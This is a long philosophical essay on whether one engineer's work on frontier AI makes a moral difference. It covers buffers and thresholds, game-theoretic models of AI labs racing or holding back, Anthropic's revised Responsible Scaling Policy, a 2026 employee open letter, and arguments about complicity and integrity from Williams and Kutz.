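Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that we usually know enough to see that this calculation is wrong. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time, which is 5,000 more than usual. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding those 5,000 shirts, or one expected shirt. But a buyer who knows the sales figures knows that sales of exactly 18,001 are far less likely than that, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

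Richard's surplus is a buffer, meaning slack that absorbs small changes before they reach the person who decides how much to produce. Budolfson finds buffers throughout real supply chains. Shops sell old meat to dog food plants, and ranchers respond to a bad year by feeding their cattle less. Switching off a light lowers the meter reading, but the change disappears when the power company adds up its figures. He thinks a buffer's reliability matters more than its size. If a buffer is always there, even a small one makes it very unlikely that one person's act will be pivotal, just as a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election when one candidate has a dependable lead.

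To see what a buffer does to the software example, suppose the company has fixed its release date. It would go ahead with as few as 90 improvements, and the team reliably finishes about 100. The release still does 1,000 units of harm, so the average is still 10 units per improvement. But an engineer's improvement matters only if the team would otherwise finish exactly 89, and suppose the chance of that is 1 in 10,000. Her expected harm is now

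1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 units

which is a hundredth of the average.

| What the engineer knows | Chance that her improvement is pivotal | Expected harm in units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how many improvements the others will make | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| The date is fixed and the team has reliable slack | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| The team will certainly make 250 improvements, including hers, at a company that puts out one release per 100 | 0 | 0 |
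| The team will certainly make 300, including hers, at the same company | 1 | 1,000 |

A buffer protects the release against small groups as well as individuals. If ten engineers withheld one improvement each, the company would still have 90 and would still go ahead. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues more generally in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that the best arguments that one person's restraint is futile are equally good arguments that the restraint of everyone likely to join in would be futile too. This makes the problem seem somewhat less paradoxical, but it does not help the engineer much if she has eleven colleagues who might act with her.

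Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020) is the most thorough defence of the expected-harm approach. He replies that a buffer moves thresholds further apart but does not abolish them. An individual is then less likely to reach a threshold, but the effect of reaching it is generally larger. Richard's customers can ignore the threshold only because in the story they know where it is and how many shirts he sells. Real shoppers know that the chicken trade has buffers, but they do not know where the resulting thresholds lie, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts do.

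Budolfson's ranchers may keep the same number of cattle this year whatever happens to the price of beef. Hedden answers that low profits this year leave them less to invest next year, and some may switch to sheep. Consequentialists care about these later effects too. Hedden also points out that the expected harm of a purchase can fall well below the average and still be enough to make the purchase wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of 100 chicken dinners, buying a chicken is wrong even if it adds only a little over a hundredth of a bird to expected production.

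Hedden concedes in a footnote that his argument would fail if somebody arranged production so that demand stayed away from the thresholds, as Richard might. He sees little sign of this in the chicken trade, where many independent farmers each look after their own business. The concession matters more for technology, because a single company with a launch date could plan its production this way.

### Harms with no sharp threshold

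All this assumes there is a threshold to cross. Kagan claims there always is one, even in the torture chamber. Asked whether he is in pain, the victim says no when no switches are turned and says he is in agony when all 1,000 are. Somewhere in between, his answer must change from one switch to the next, if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. Kagan concludes that at least one switch changes how the victim feels, so each torturer has some chance of turning it.

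Julia Nefsky replied in the same journal in the same year. One of her objections, as Hedden reports it, is that the victim's answers may not match his pain, since damage to his body could make him more inclined to say "yes" while he feels the same. Another is that Kagan shows at most that two neighbouring states feel different, which does not make either of them worse. Nefsky also discusses a village whose people overfish their lake. Kagan supposes that one fish too many makes the stock collapse, but she suggests that there may be no precise point after which the stock cannot recover.

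The fishing example seems to me the weakest of these. If the stock loses its health gradually, each extra fish caught does a little damage, and Glover's principle applies instead of Kagan's. Her case about fairness is harder to dismiss. An international committee has to divide a large supply of clean water between two poor communities with equal claims to it. Giving a few more drops to one side does not make the division less fair, but giving it enough extra drops plainly would.

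Hedden answers these objections without relying on what the victim says. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, and it is not. So some switch must make the pain worse, even if the victim can't tell, just as a room can warm by less than a thermometer can register. The same reasoning applies to the water, because "exactly as fair as" is transitive too. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) similarly argues that all the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind, though he finds a different problem with Kagan's argument.

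Hedden recognises that this still leaves a gap. Two outcomes can be so different in kind that neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal. Philosophers say that such outcomes are on a par. Careers in philosophy and journalism may be on a par for someone, and an extra $100 in salary would not settle the choice. A series of small steps could then lead from a good outcome to a bad one without any single step making things worse. Hedden thinks climate change may be like this, since each small rise in emissions helps some people and animals while harming others. AI development could be like this too. A slightly more capable model may help a doctor find a diagnosis and help a fraudster write to his victims, and there may be no exact way to weigh the benefit against the harm.

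Hedden's solution uses probabilities. Suppose 100 engineers could each add one improvement, and one of them has no idea how many of the other 99 will do so, so she treats every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely. If she adds hers, the total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, rather than any number from 0 to 99. Each total from 1 to 99 is as likely either way, so adding hers only replaces a 1 in 100 chance of no improvements with a 1 in 100 chance of all 100. If all 100 together are clearly worse than none, she should not add hers, even if no single improvement makes things worse.

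This argument is elegant but relies on a demanding premise. An engineer who works down the corridor from the other 99 knows that nearly all of them will do their jobs. Hedden concedes that the verdict may change as a person learns more about what others will do, and that it depends on how much of the comparison is a matter of parity. Nefsky has since offered a different argument, that people can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. *Reasons not to take part that do not depend on making a difference* considers this argument.

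### Which model fits AI work

An engineer's work can bring a release forward, and it can make the released system more capable. Buffers affect the two very differently.

If a company launches its system as soon as it is ready, every improvement brings the release date forward by a small amount, as in Glover's electricity example. If the company instead launches only on four fixed dates a year, 90 days apart, the engineer's 2.125 days will usually change nothing. But they have about a 2.4% chance of getting the system ready for an earlier date, which would bring the release forward by 90 days. The average is again 2.125 days, so Kagan's arithmetic still holds, provided the system is equally likely to be ready at any point in the quarter.

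Managers deliberately leave slack in the schedule so that one late engineer cannot delay a launch. Hedden's footnote describes this arrangement, and it makes Budolfson's argument stronger here than it is for chickens. If the slack cuts the engineer's chance of shifting the launch to 1 in 10,000, she brings it forward by an expected 0.009 days, and the expected number of deaths she causes falls from about 21 to 0.09. Eleven engineers in her position would still cause about one expected death between them, which is a large harm to weigh against a preference for one employer over another.

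The figure of 0.09 is probably too low, because a team that finishes early can use the time it saved even if the launch date doesn't move. It can start on the next system sooner. Hedden makes this point about ranchers and their later investments, and it seems at least as strong for a company that builds one model after another. The team can also spend the spare days making the current system more capable.

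In most gains in capability, one engineer's contribution is too small for any user to notice. But the gains accumulate, and so does any harm that comes in degrees, such as the number of people a fraudster can deceive in a day. Other harms may have a threshold. If a model is just short of being able to break into a power grid, a small improvement might make it able to. A manager can say how much slack there is before a launch, but nobody can say with much confidence how close the next system is to an ability like that, and no one has set a safety margin. Kagan's appeal to ignorance is therefore much more convincing for capability than for launch dates.

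Some work adds nothing. Parfit describes 1,000 people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. If someone arrives with another pint when the cart is full, adding it would only make a pint run down the drain, so he has no moral reason to add it. The same can happen in software. Ten engineers may try to speed up the same piece of code when the company will use only the fastest version. The other nine add nothing to the system unless someone borrows their ideas, and the winner adds only the extra speed of her version over the next best. But none of them knows beforehand who will win, so each should still count a one-in-ten chance of adding that extra speed.

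The total harm may also depend on how other companies react. Glover describes "spirals", in which a change in the numbers affects what people do next. A small party that loses votes looks hopeless and loses more, and a falling currency frightens off more buyers. In the same way, a release that comes early or performs unusually well could push rivals to hurry. Glover admits that no one can say where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow. When one seems possible, he thinks a consequentialist should include its effects in the total and count her own fraction of them, however small.

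## Whether to reason from what others will do

If one company's early release can push its rivals to hurry, then what the rivals do depends partly on what that company does. This is a problem for premise 3 of the no-difference argument, which lets a person treat what others will do as a fixed fact. Some critics reject the premise outright and think a developer should decide what to do without considering what others will do.

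A person making a decision can cite what others will do as a forecast or as an excuse. An engineer who says "they would replace me within three months" may be making a forecast, which bears on how much harm her work adds. If she says it only to feel no worse than her colleagues, it is an excuse. Her words are the same either way, so a better sign is whether she would act differently if the facts changed. Suppose her manager tells her that the company would leave her post empty. In the invented case, her counterfactual difference then rises from about two days to ten. If she stays without reconsidering, the prospect of being replaced was not her reason for staying.

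Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, thinks the risks of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, currently outweigh its direct benefits. In his view, a company can justify trying only by appealing to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds that this appeal is easy to abuse, for instance by people who say that others will build it anyway and they want to be part of the action.

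### Putting one's own conduct first

In 1985 the Pentagon invited the software engineer David Parnas to join a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had no objection to military work and had advised the US Navy for years, but he soon resigned because he had concluded that nobody could write trustworthy software for the shield. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions before the first attack, and they would have no time to correct it during one.

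In *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1987), Parnas recalls people telling him that the government had made up its mind, that it would spend the money anyway, and that his resignation would not stop the programme. He agrees with the last point, but compares resigning to refusing to drop litter. One person's refusal does not clean the streets, though they will never be clean unless individuals refuse. He argues that if everybody who knew the shield would be untrustworthy declined to work on it, there would be no programme.

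That may well be true, but the others did not decline. The panel carried on without Parnas and reported that December that suitable software was feasible. His resignation did start a public argument about the software, because people listen when a well-known expert gives up a well-paid post. An unknown engineer could not count on the same attention. But Parnas did not base his decision on a forecast of its effects. He held that professionals are responsible for their own actions, whatever an authority has decided, and must ask whether a task benefits society before they take it on.

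Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had attacked the same kind of talk a decade earlier. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility. One of his examples was speech recognition research, which he feared would make it easier for governments to eavesdrop. People talked about such machines as though they were bound to arrive, although particular officials had chosen to fund the research and particular scientists to do it.

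Speech recognition did arrive and is now on most smartphones, so the belief that it was inevitable proved a fairly good forecast. Weizenbaum's complaint still holds, because "it will come eventually" leaves open when it will come, who will control it and whether a given person should help.

He also wanted each individual to act as if the whole future of humanity depended on him. This helps counter excuses, but it is bad advice if taken literally. In an example of Parfit's, four people can rescue a group of trapped miners without help, while a fifth could save ten other people. If the fifth believed that the miners depended on him, he would join the four and leave the ten to die.

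### "What if everyone did that?"

Parnas's remark about litter is a version of an old test, which Matuschak also applied to his own AI designs. A person asks what would happen if everyone acted as she plans to, and refrains if the result would be terrible. In Immanuel Kant's version, she asks whether she could will that everyone follow the principle behind her act. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it could not will this, because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them.

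The test works well for identifying people who make an exception of themselves. An engineer clearly fails it if she hopes that everyone else will show restraint so that her own work does little harm. But as a complete guide, the test has three well-known defects.

The test "What if everybody did that?" rules out harmless choices. If everybody became a software engineer, nobody would grow food and we would all starve. The philosopher Marcus Singer dealt with this in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) by excluding cases in which it would also be a disaster if nobody did the thing. The test therefore doesn't apply to farming, since it would be a disaster if either nobody farmed or everybody did nothing else.

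The verdict also depends on how the person describes her act. Taking the same job sounds wrong if she asks "What if everyone helped to speed up dangerous AI?" but harmless if she asks "What if everyone took a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise fill?" David Lyons argued in 1965 that if the description covers everything that affects the consequences, including other people's behaviour, the test gives the same answer as asking what the single act would do. An engineer who describes her situation fully would then be using the replacement formula again.

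The third defect is the most serious for AI. The test shows what would be best if everyone complied, but a person who follows it when others do not may do harm. A country that disarms because universal disarmament would bring peace may invite an invasion.

### When ignoring others makes things worse

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example of this problem in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), although their example concerns only one person's conduct. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declined, the editor would find someone less expert who would write it. Jackson and Pargetter ask whether he should accept.

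Jackson and Pargetter think he should decline. Their view, actualism, is that what a person ought to do depends on what would actually happen if they did it. Their opponents, possibilists, think he ought to accept because he could accept and then write the review, and they object that actualism lets him use his own laziness as an excuse. Jackson and Pargetter reply that he still ought to accept *and* write, and is at fault for not doing so, but that it doesn't follow that he ought to accept.

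The objection has some force against the professor, who could simply sit down and write, but much less when the predictable failure is someone else's. If a person may take her own future failings into account, she may surely do the same with those of a rival company she does not control.

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) describes two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot communicate. The outcome is worth 10 to the world if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced 6 to 0. Both have reasoned correctly from each other's conduct and still missed the best outcome. But the universalisation test can also fail, since it tells Whiff to push even when Poof is asleep and the result will be worth 0.

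Regan's solution is that each person should cooperate with whoever else is willing. It works in steps:

1. Be ready to take part in a joint plan.
2. Find out who else is ready.
3. Predict what everyone else will do.
4. Work out the best plan for the willing group, given that prediction, and do one's part in it.

Regan thus takes as given what people unwilling to cooperate will do, but treats the willing as partners who can still decide how to act. Under Premise 3, everyone counts as unwilling.

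For the engineer, this changes the arithmetic. When she leaves alone, the company is certain to replace her and she slows the development by 2.125 days. Suppose instead that 20 engineers like her leave together and the company can find only eight people with the right skills. Each one's chance of replacement falls to 0.4, and the delay from each departure rises to

10 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7875) = 6.85 days

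or 137 days for all 20, if the effects simply add up. Had the same 20 people left one by one, years apart, they would have delayed the system by 42.5 days. Their departures are worth more together because they exhaust the supply of replacements.

Regan's rule is hard to follow in an office. An engineer takes a risk by asking colleagues who might leave, and those who sound willing over lunch may not resign. If she finds nobody, she is back to the 2.125 days under the rule.

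### Two companies that can hold back or race

Game theorists study choices of this kind with payoff tables. In this example, two AI companies can each hold back or race. The numbers are invented and represent how good a company considers an outcome, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. Each pair lists the company's own payoff first, then its rival's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a company is to race while its rival holds back.

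| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a company earns 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company earns 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing earns it more in both cases, so two companies that each look after themselves will both race and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each if both had held back.

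An assurance game differs in one important respect. A company whose rival holds back would rather hold back too.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here the best choice depends on what the rival will do. Let *p* be the probability that it holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when

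4*p* > *p* + 2, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

A company that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it wants both companies to hold back and its rival may want the same.

The remedies therefore differ. In an assurance game, companies need good reason to believe that the others will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, that belief makes no difference, because a company still gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back. Someone has to change the payoffs with penalties or inspections. Evidence of danger can also change them, because an executive who comes to think that even the winner might lose control of its AI will no longer rank winning alone above mutual restraint.

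Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the real companies. The usual evidence for this model is that no company will slow down alone. But the same would be true in an assurance game if the companies put *p* below two-thirds, so this evidence cannot show which game they are in.

The tables also show that a company's higher payoff from racing does not settle what anyone ought to do. Suppose an employee cares equally about both companies' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 6 if both hold back, 4 if one races and 2 if both do, so she would want her company to hold back whatever its rival did. In the assurance game, the total is 3 if only one races and 4 if both do, so she would need to estimate *p*. Holding back would be best if *p* were above 1/6, which is far lower than the company's own threshold.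 These totals exclude the public, who might gain most from restraint.

### If your choice is evidence about theirs

Some philosophers believe that even a selfish company in the prisoner's dilemma can have a reason to hold back. Suppose the two companies have similar leaders who know the same facts and have read the same arguments. If one company's leaders decide to hold back, that is evidence that the other's will do the same. Followers of evidential decision theory choose the act that would lead them to expect the best outcome, so they count this evidence as a reason to hold back.

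Let *m* be the chance that the rival makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. In the prisoner's dilemma, the averages are

holding back: 3*m* + 0(1 − *m*) = 3*m*

racing: 1*m* + 4(1 − *m*) = 4 − 3*m*

so holding back is better when *m* is above 2/3. With a 90% chance of matching, it is worth 2.7 and racing only 1.3.

Causal decision theorists deny that this is a reason to hold back. They count only what a choice causes, and one company's private decision does not cause the other's. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 1, so racing is better whatever *p* is. On their view, a company that holds back because doing so is evidence that its rival will too is like a man who avoids the doctor because people in waiting rooms are often ill. Evidentialists answer that two companies that both reason as evidentialists get 3 each, while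 two that both reason causally get 1 each. Philosophers have argued over this since Robert Nozick published a related puzzle in 1969, with little sign of agreement.

Even an evidentialist needs *m* to be high. In 1983 the writer Douglas Hofstadter put a prisoner's dilemma to 20 acquaintances, hoping that people who reasoned alike would see that they should all cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so anyone who cooperated because she expected the others to mirror her was mostly wrong.

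Carlsmith takes the evidential argument seriously and asks whether it means Anthropic should stop. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a company might have to follow the policy it wants every participant to follow. He objects that the beliefs and aims of some participants, and of some who may join later, suggest they would race whatever anyone else did. Their choices are not correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic's restraint is not evidence that they would hold back too. He notes that, under some decision theories, Anthropic might instead have to follow the policy these racers would adopt if they had better views, but he finds this less natural.

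His objection is weaker in the two-company table than one might expect. Suppose the rival races regardless with probability *r* and otherwise does what this company does. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *r*), while racing is worth 1, because the rival races either way. Holding back is better unless *r* exceeds 2/3, so a company should race only if it is fairly sure that its rival will race regardless.

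However, the real race has more than two participants, which supports Carlsmith's argument. If the danger comes from whoever builds superintelligence first, one determined racer near the front can undo the restraint of all the others. How near it is matters a lot, because if it is nine months behind, the others can still slow down for a while before it catches up.

People's decisions may be more strongly correlated inside a company. If an engineer resigns over an argument that hundreds of her colleagues have also read, her decision is some evidence that a few of them will resign too. But it is evidence only about colleagues who share her doubts, and there may be few of them.

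### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic faced the choice between unilateral and conditional restraint in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the pledge's escape clause through successive versions. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it also applied if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, relying on the no-difference argument that its models would add only a small extra risk.

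In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

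Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that a single company might be unable to implement some of the planned safeguards, such as a security standard that would probably require help from national security agencies.

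Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, gives a less flattering reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the old rules created enormous pressure to conclude that a model was not dangerous, because the opposite conclusion could have forced a costly pause with little public benefit. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure himself.

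He also denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some firms not far behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by racing when its rival holds back, so this does not support his denial. He would have to show that these firms would refuse even a joint slowdown, as Carlsmith says some participants would.

Many critics accepted that the old pledge was unworkable but objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought Anthropic should never have published the policy, was right to abandon it and should still answer for having done so. The blogger thezvi quotes both Habryka and Ruben Bloom in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Employees had similarly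 reassured Bloom in 2022 that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later did.

The dispute closely resembles the one about Professor Procrastinate. If Anthropic was never going to pause, admitting this is better than leaving people to rely on a pause that would not come. Williams and Freund came to this view after a negative first reaction. But the professor is still deciding whether to accept the invitation, whereas Anthropic had made its pledge more than two years earlier, and people had since taken jobs there or softened their criticism because of it.

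Other critics attacked the forecast itself. thezvi argues that by endorsing the logic of a race, Anthropic makes others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the company treated political will as outside its control, when its chief executive could help create it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Both objections target premise 3. A leading company makes its forecast more likely to come true by announcing that "nobody will slow down", but an engineer who says the same to a friend does not.

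Anthropic replaced the pledge with conditional commitments. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk but has not yet done so itself. A model counts as highly capable if it could, for instance, compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

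A promise to match others has the weakness that Regan found in Whiff and Poof. If two companies each promise to be careful once the other has shown that it is careful, they keep their promises if both hold back, but also if both race. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and reserve the right to relax them if others were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. In an assurance game, the starting point may decide which outcome the companies reach.

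Other companies have similar clauses. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

### A letter from the employees

In July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies tried to change what the companies could expect of each other. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they write that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also write that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development, but they do not yet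 ask anyone to slow down.

By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough count from 28 July in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

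The signatories didn't promise to do anything. They could go straight back to training models, and most presumably did. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder. In 1985 and 1986, thousands of physicists and engineers who opposed SDI had gone further and pledged not to take its research money.

The letter could still be useful in an assurance game. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because it helps establish common knowledge that the companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An executive who privately favours restraint may race because she believes her counterparts don't favour it. If she learns that they do, and that they know she does too, she has reason to raise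 her estimate of *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma the signatures would do little by themselves, but the tools the letter calls for could help governments catch and punish a company that raced.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the letter too soft. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about its safety as widely as experts disagree about AI's. thezvi thinks fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. Regan's method usually involves this trade-off, because a plan that suits a larger group of willing people generally requires less of each of them.

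### Who moves first

Two months later, on 12 September, a company leader did ask for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anyone who in February had treated their positions as fixed would have been surprised.

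Amodei proposed three steps, and only the first was unconditional. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, supported the call to slow down but thought research was unlikely to slow. He said companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public.

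The evaluators matter for any promise to match a rival, because a company has to see what its rival is doing to match it. Anthropic and OpenAI could each let the evaluators in without falling far behind, which probably explains why they agreed so quickly. Agreeing to slow down is harder and may be illegal. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a US court could treat such a deal as a conspiracy between competitors to restrict output. The companies therefore need the government's help even if they trust each other completely.

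There was little sign of support for the proposed AI slowdown. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Amodei had long argued that a careful company at the frontier improves the others by example. In a second essay in November, he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He said those companies then nearly always took more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this happens but replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race. If rivals copy both its caution and its speed, Anthropic cannot take credit for their caution while treating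 their racing as inevitable.

China is the usual example of a competitor that will race regardless of what others do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether China's pace is independent of America's. The article puts Chinese companies about six or seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have already tested and pick up ideas from published research. If American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six more months to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it.

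These estimates are rough, and a longer slowdown would give Chinese companies time to develop more methods of their own. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a country can race regardless of what its rivals decide and still progress more slowly when they slow down.

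## Reasons not to take part that do not depend on making a difference

In most versions of the invented case so far, the engineer has made some difference, even if it was only two days. Suppose now that she makes none. An equally good engineer from outside the field can start on the day she leaves, so *q* and *r* are 1, *g* is 0, and

D = 10[1 − 1 × (1 − 0) × 1] = 0 days

Nobody imitates her either, and her resignation would persuade no one. Premise 4 of the no-difference argument then implies that she does nothing wrong, because it says that only the difference she makes to the harm can count against taking part.

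Few people accept that a person has no reason to refrain from a killing that would happen anyway. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes a man who is certain to shoot another man dead. A third person could fire at the same moment without making the death any more painful. The extra bullet would change nothing, yet there is plainly a reason not to fire it. The legal philosopher John Gardner distinguishes the aim of reducing the number of wrongs in the world, which nobody can do if a wrong is certain to happen, from the aim of not being the person who commits it.

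But an engineer who writes chip-design tools is not shooting anybody. If premise 4 is false in her case too, something about her or her work must give her a reason to refuse, even though refusing will not change the harm.

### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of this kind in 1973, and the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells it. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses, and that the post would go to another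 young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research forward faster.

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most for everyone's well-being. They would tell George to accept the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he also objected that utilitarians find it obvious, as if George's opposition to the weapons hardly mattered.

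Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) distinguishes two of Williams's complaints against utilitarianism. The first is about what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. This would make George as responsible for the keener chemist's research as if he had done it himself. The second complaint, which Williams stressed more, is about integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the convictions he has built his life around, rather than honesty. A utilitarian treats George's convictions as one item in a sum, and another man's enthusiasm for weapons can outweigh them. What George must do with his working life then depends on what other people happen to want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams tried in much of his work to stop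 moral theories from alienating people from their deepest values in this way.

Utilitarians can reply that George would be miserable in the laboratory, and that his misery should be counted among the consequences. Williams did not think this helped them, because if accepting the job is right, George's misery about it is irrational by their own standards, and they should advise him to get over it.

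Williams thought that other considerations can outweigh a person's convictions. He paired George with Jim, an explorer who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 people. The soldiers' captain offers to release 19 of them if Jim shoots the other one himself, and Williams thought that Jim probably should.

Critics of George's refusal call it moral self-indulgence, because he protects his own integrity while a more zealous chemist develops weapons that may kill more people. Williams argued in a 1976 essay that this charge is fair if a person is thinking about his own goodness when he should be thinking about the weapons. But George can refuse simply because he finds the weapons abhorrent, without thinking about his integrity at all. This defends George's motives, but his refusal might still lead to more deaths by letting the research go faster.

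The engineer is in an easier position than George, because her refusal makes nobody's death more likely. If refusing is self-indulgent, she is the one who loses by it. The charge of self-indulgence has some force only if she would have given away much of her salary, like the petrochemical engineer in MacAskill's example.

The appeal to integrity is limited because it depends on what a person already cares about. A colleague who has wanted since childhood to build thinking machines could appeal to his integrity as a reason to stay. Williams's argument gives an engineer a good reason to refuse work she believes is dangerous, but it does not show that the work is wrong, and it gives a colleague who isn't troubled by the work no reason to refuse.

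### The Dresden bombers

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, looks for a reason not to take part that applies whatever a person's convictions are. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to a discussion of the case cited in Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 8,000 men flew in 1,000 aircraft, and thousands more planned and supported the raid. It probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night, though a commission of German historians later put the toll at no more than 25,000. Exactly as many people would have died if 999 aircraft had flown, so every crewman could truthfully say that he made no difference.

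Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that I am accountable for what a group does when I intentionally take part in it, however little difference I make. This requires a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's own part in something that a group does together. Each crewman had one, because he flew over Germany to do his part in what the 1,000 aircraft were doing together. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), a chapter of the book that later appeared online, Kutz calls having such an intention a "threshold condition". Someone who meets it can be accountable, but how much blame he deserves is a separate question, discussed in *Judging how much blame a small contributor bears*.

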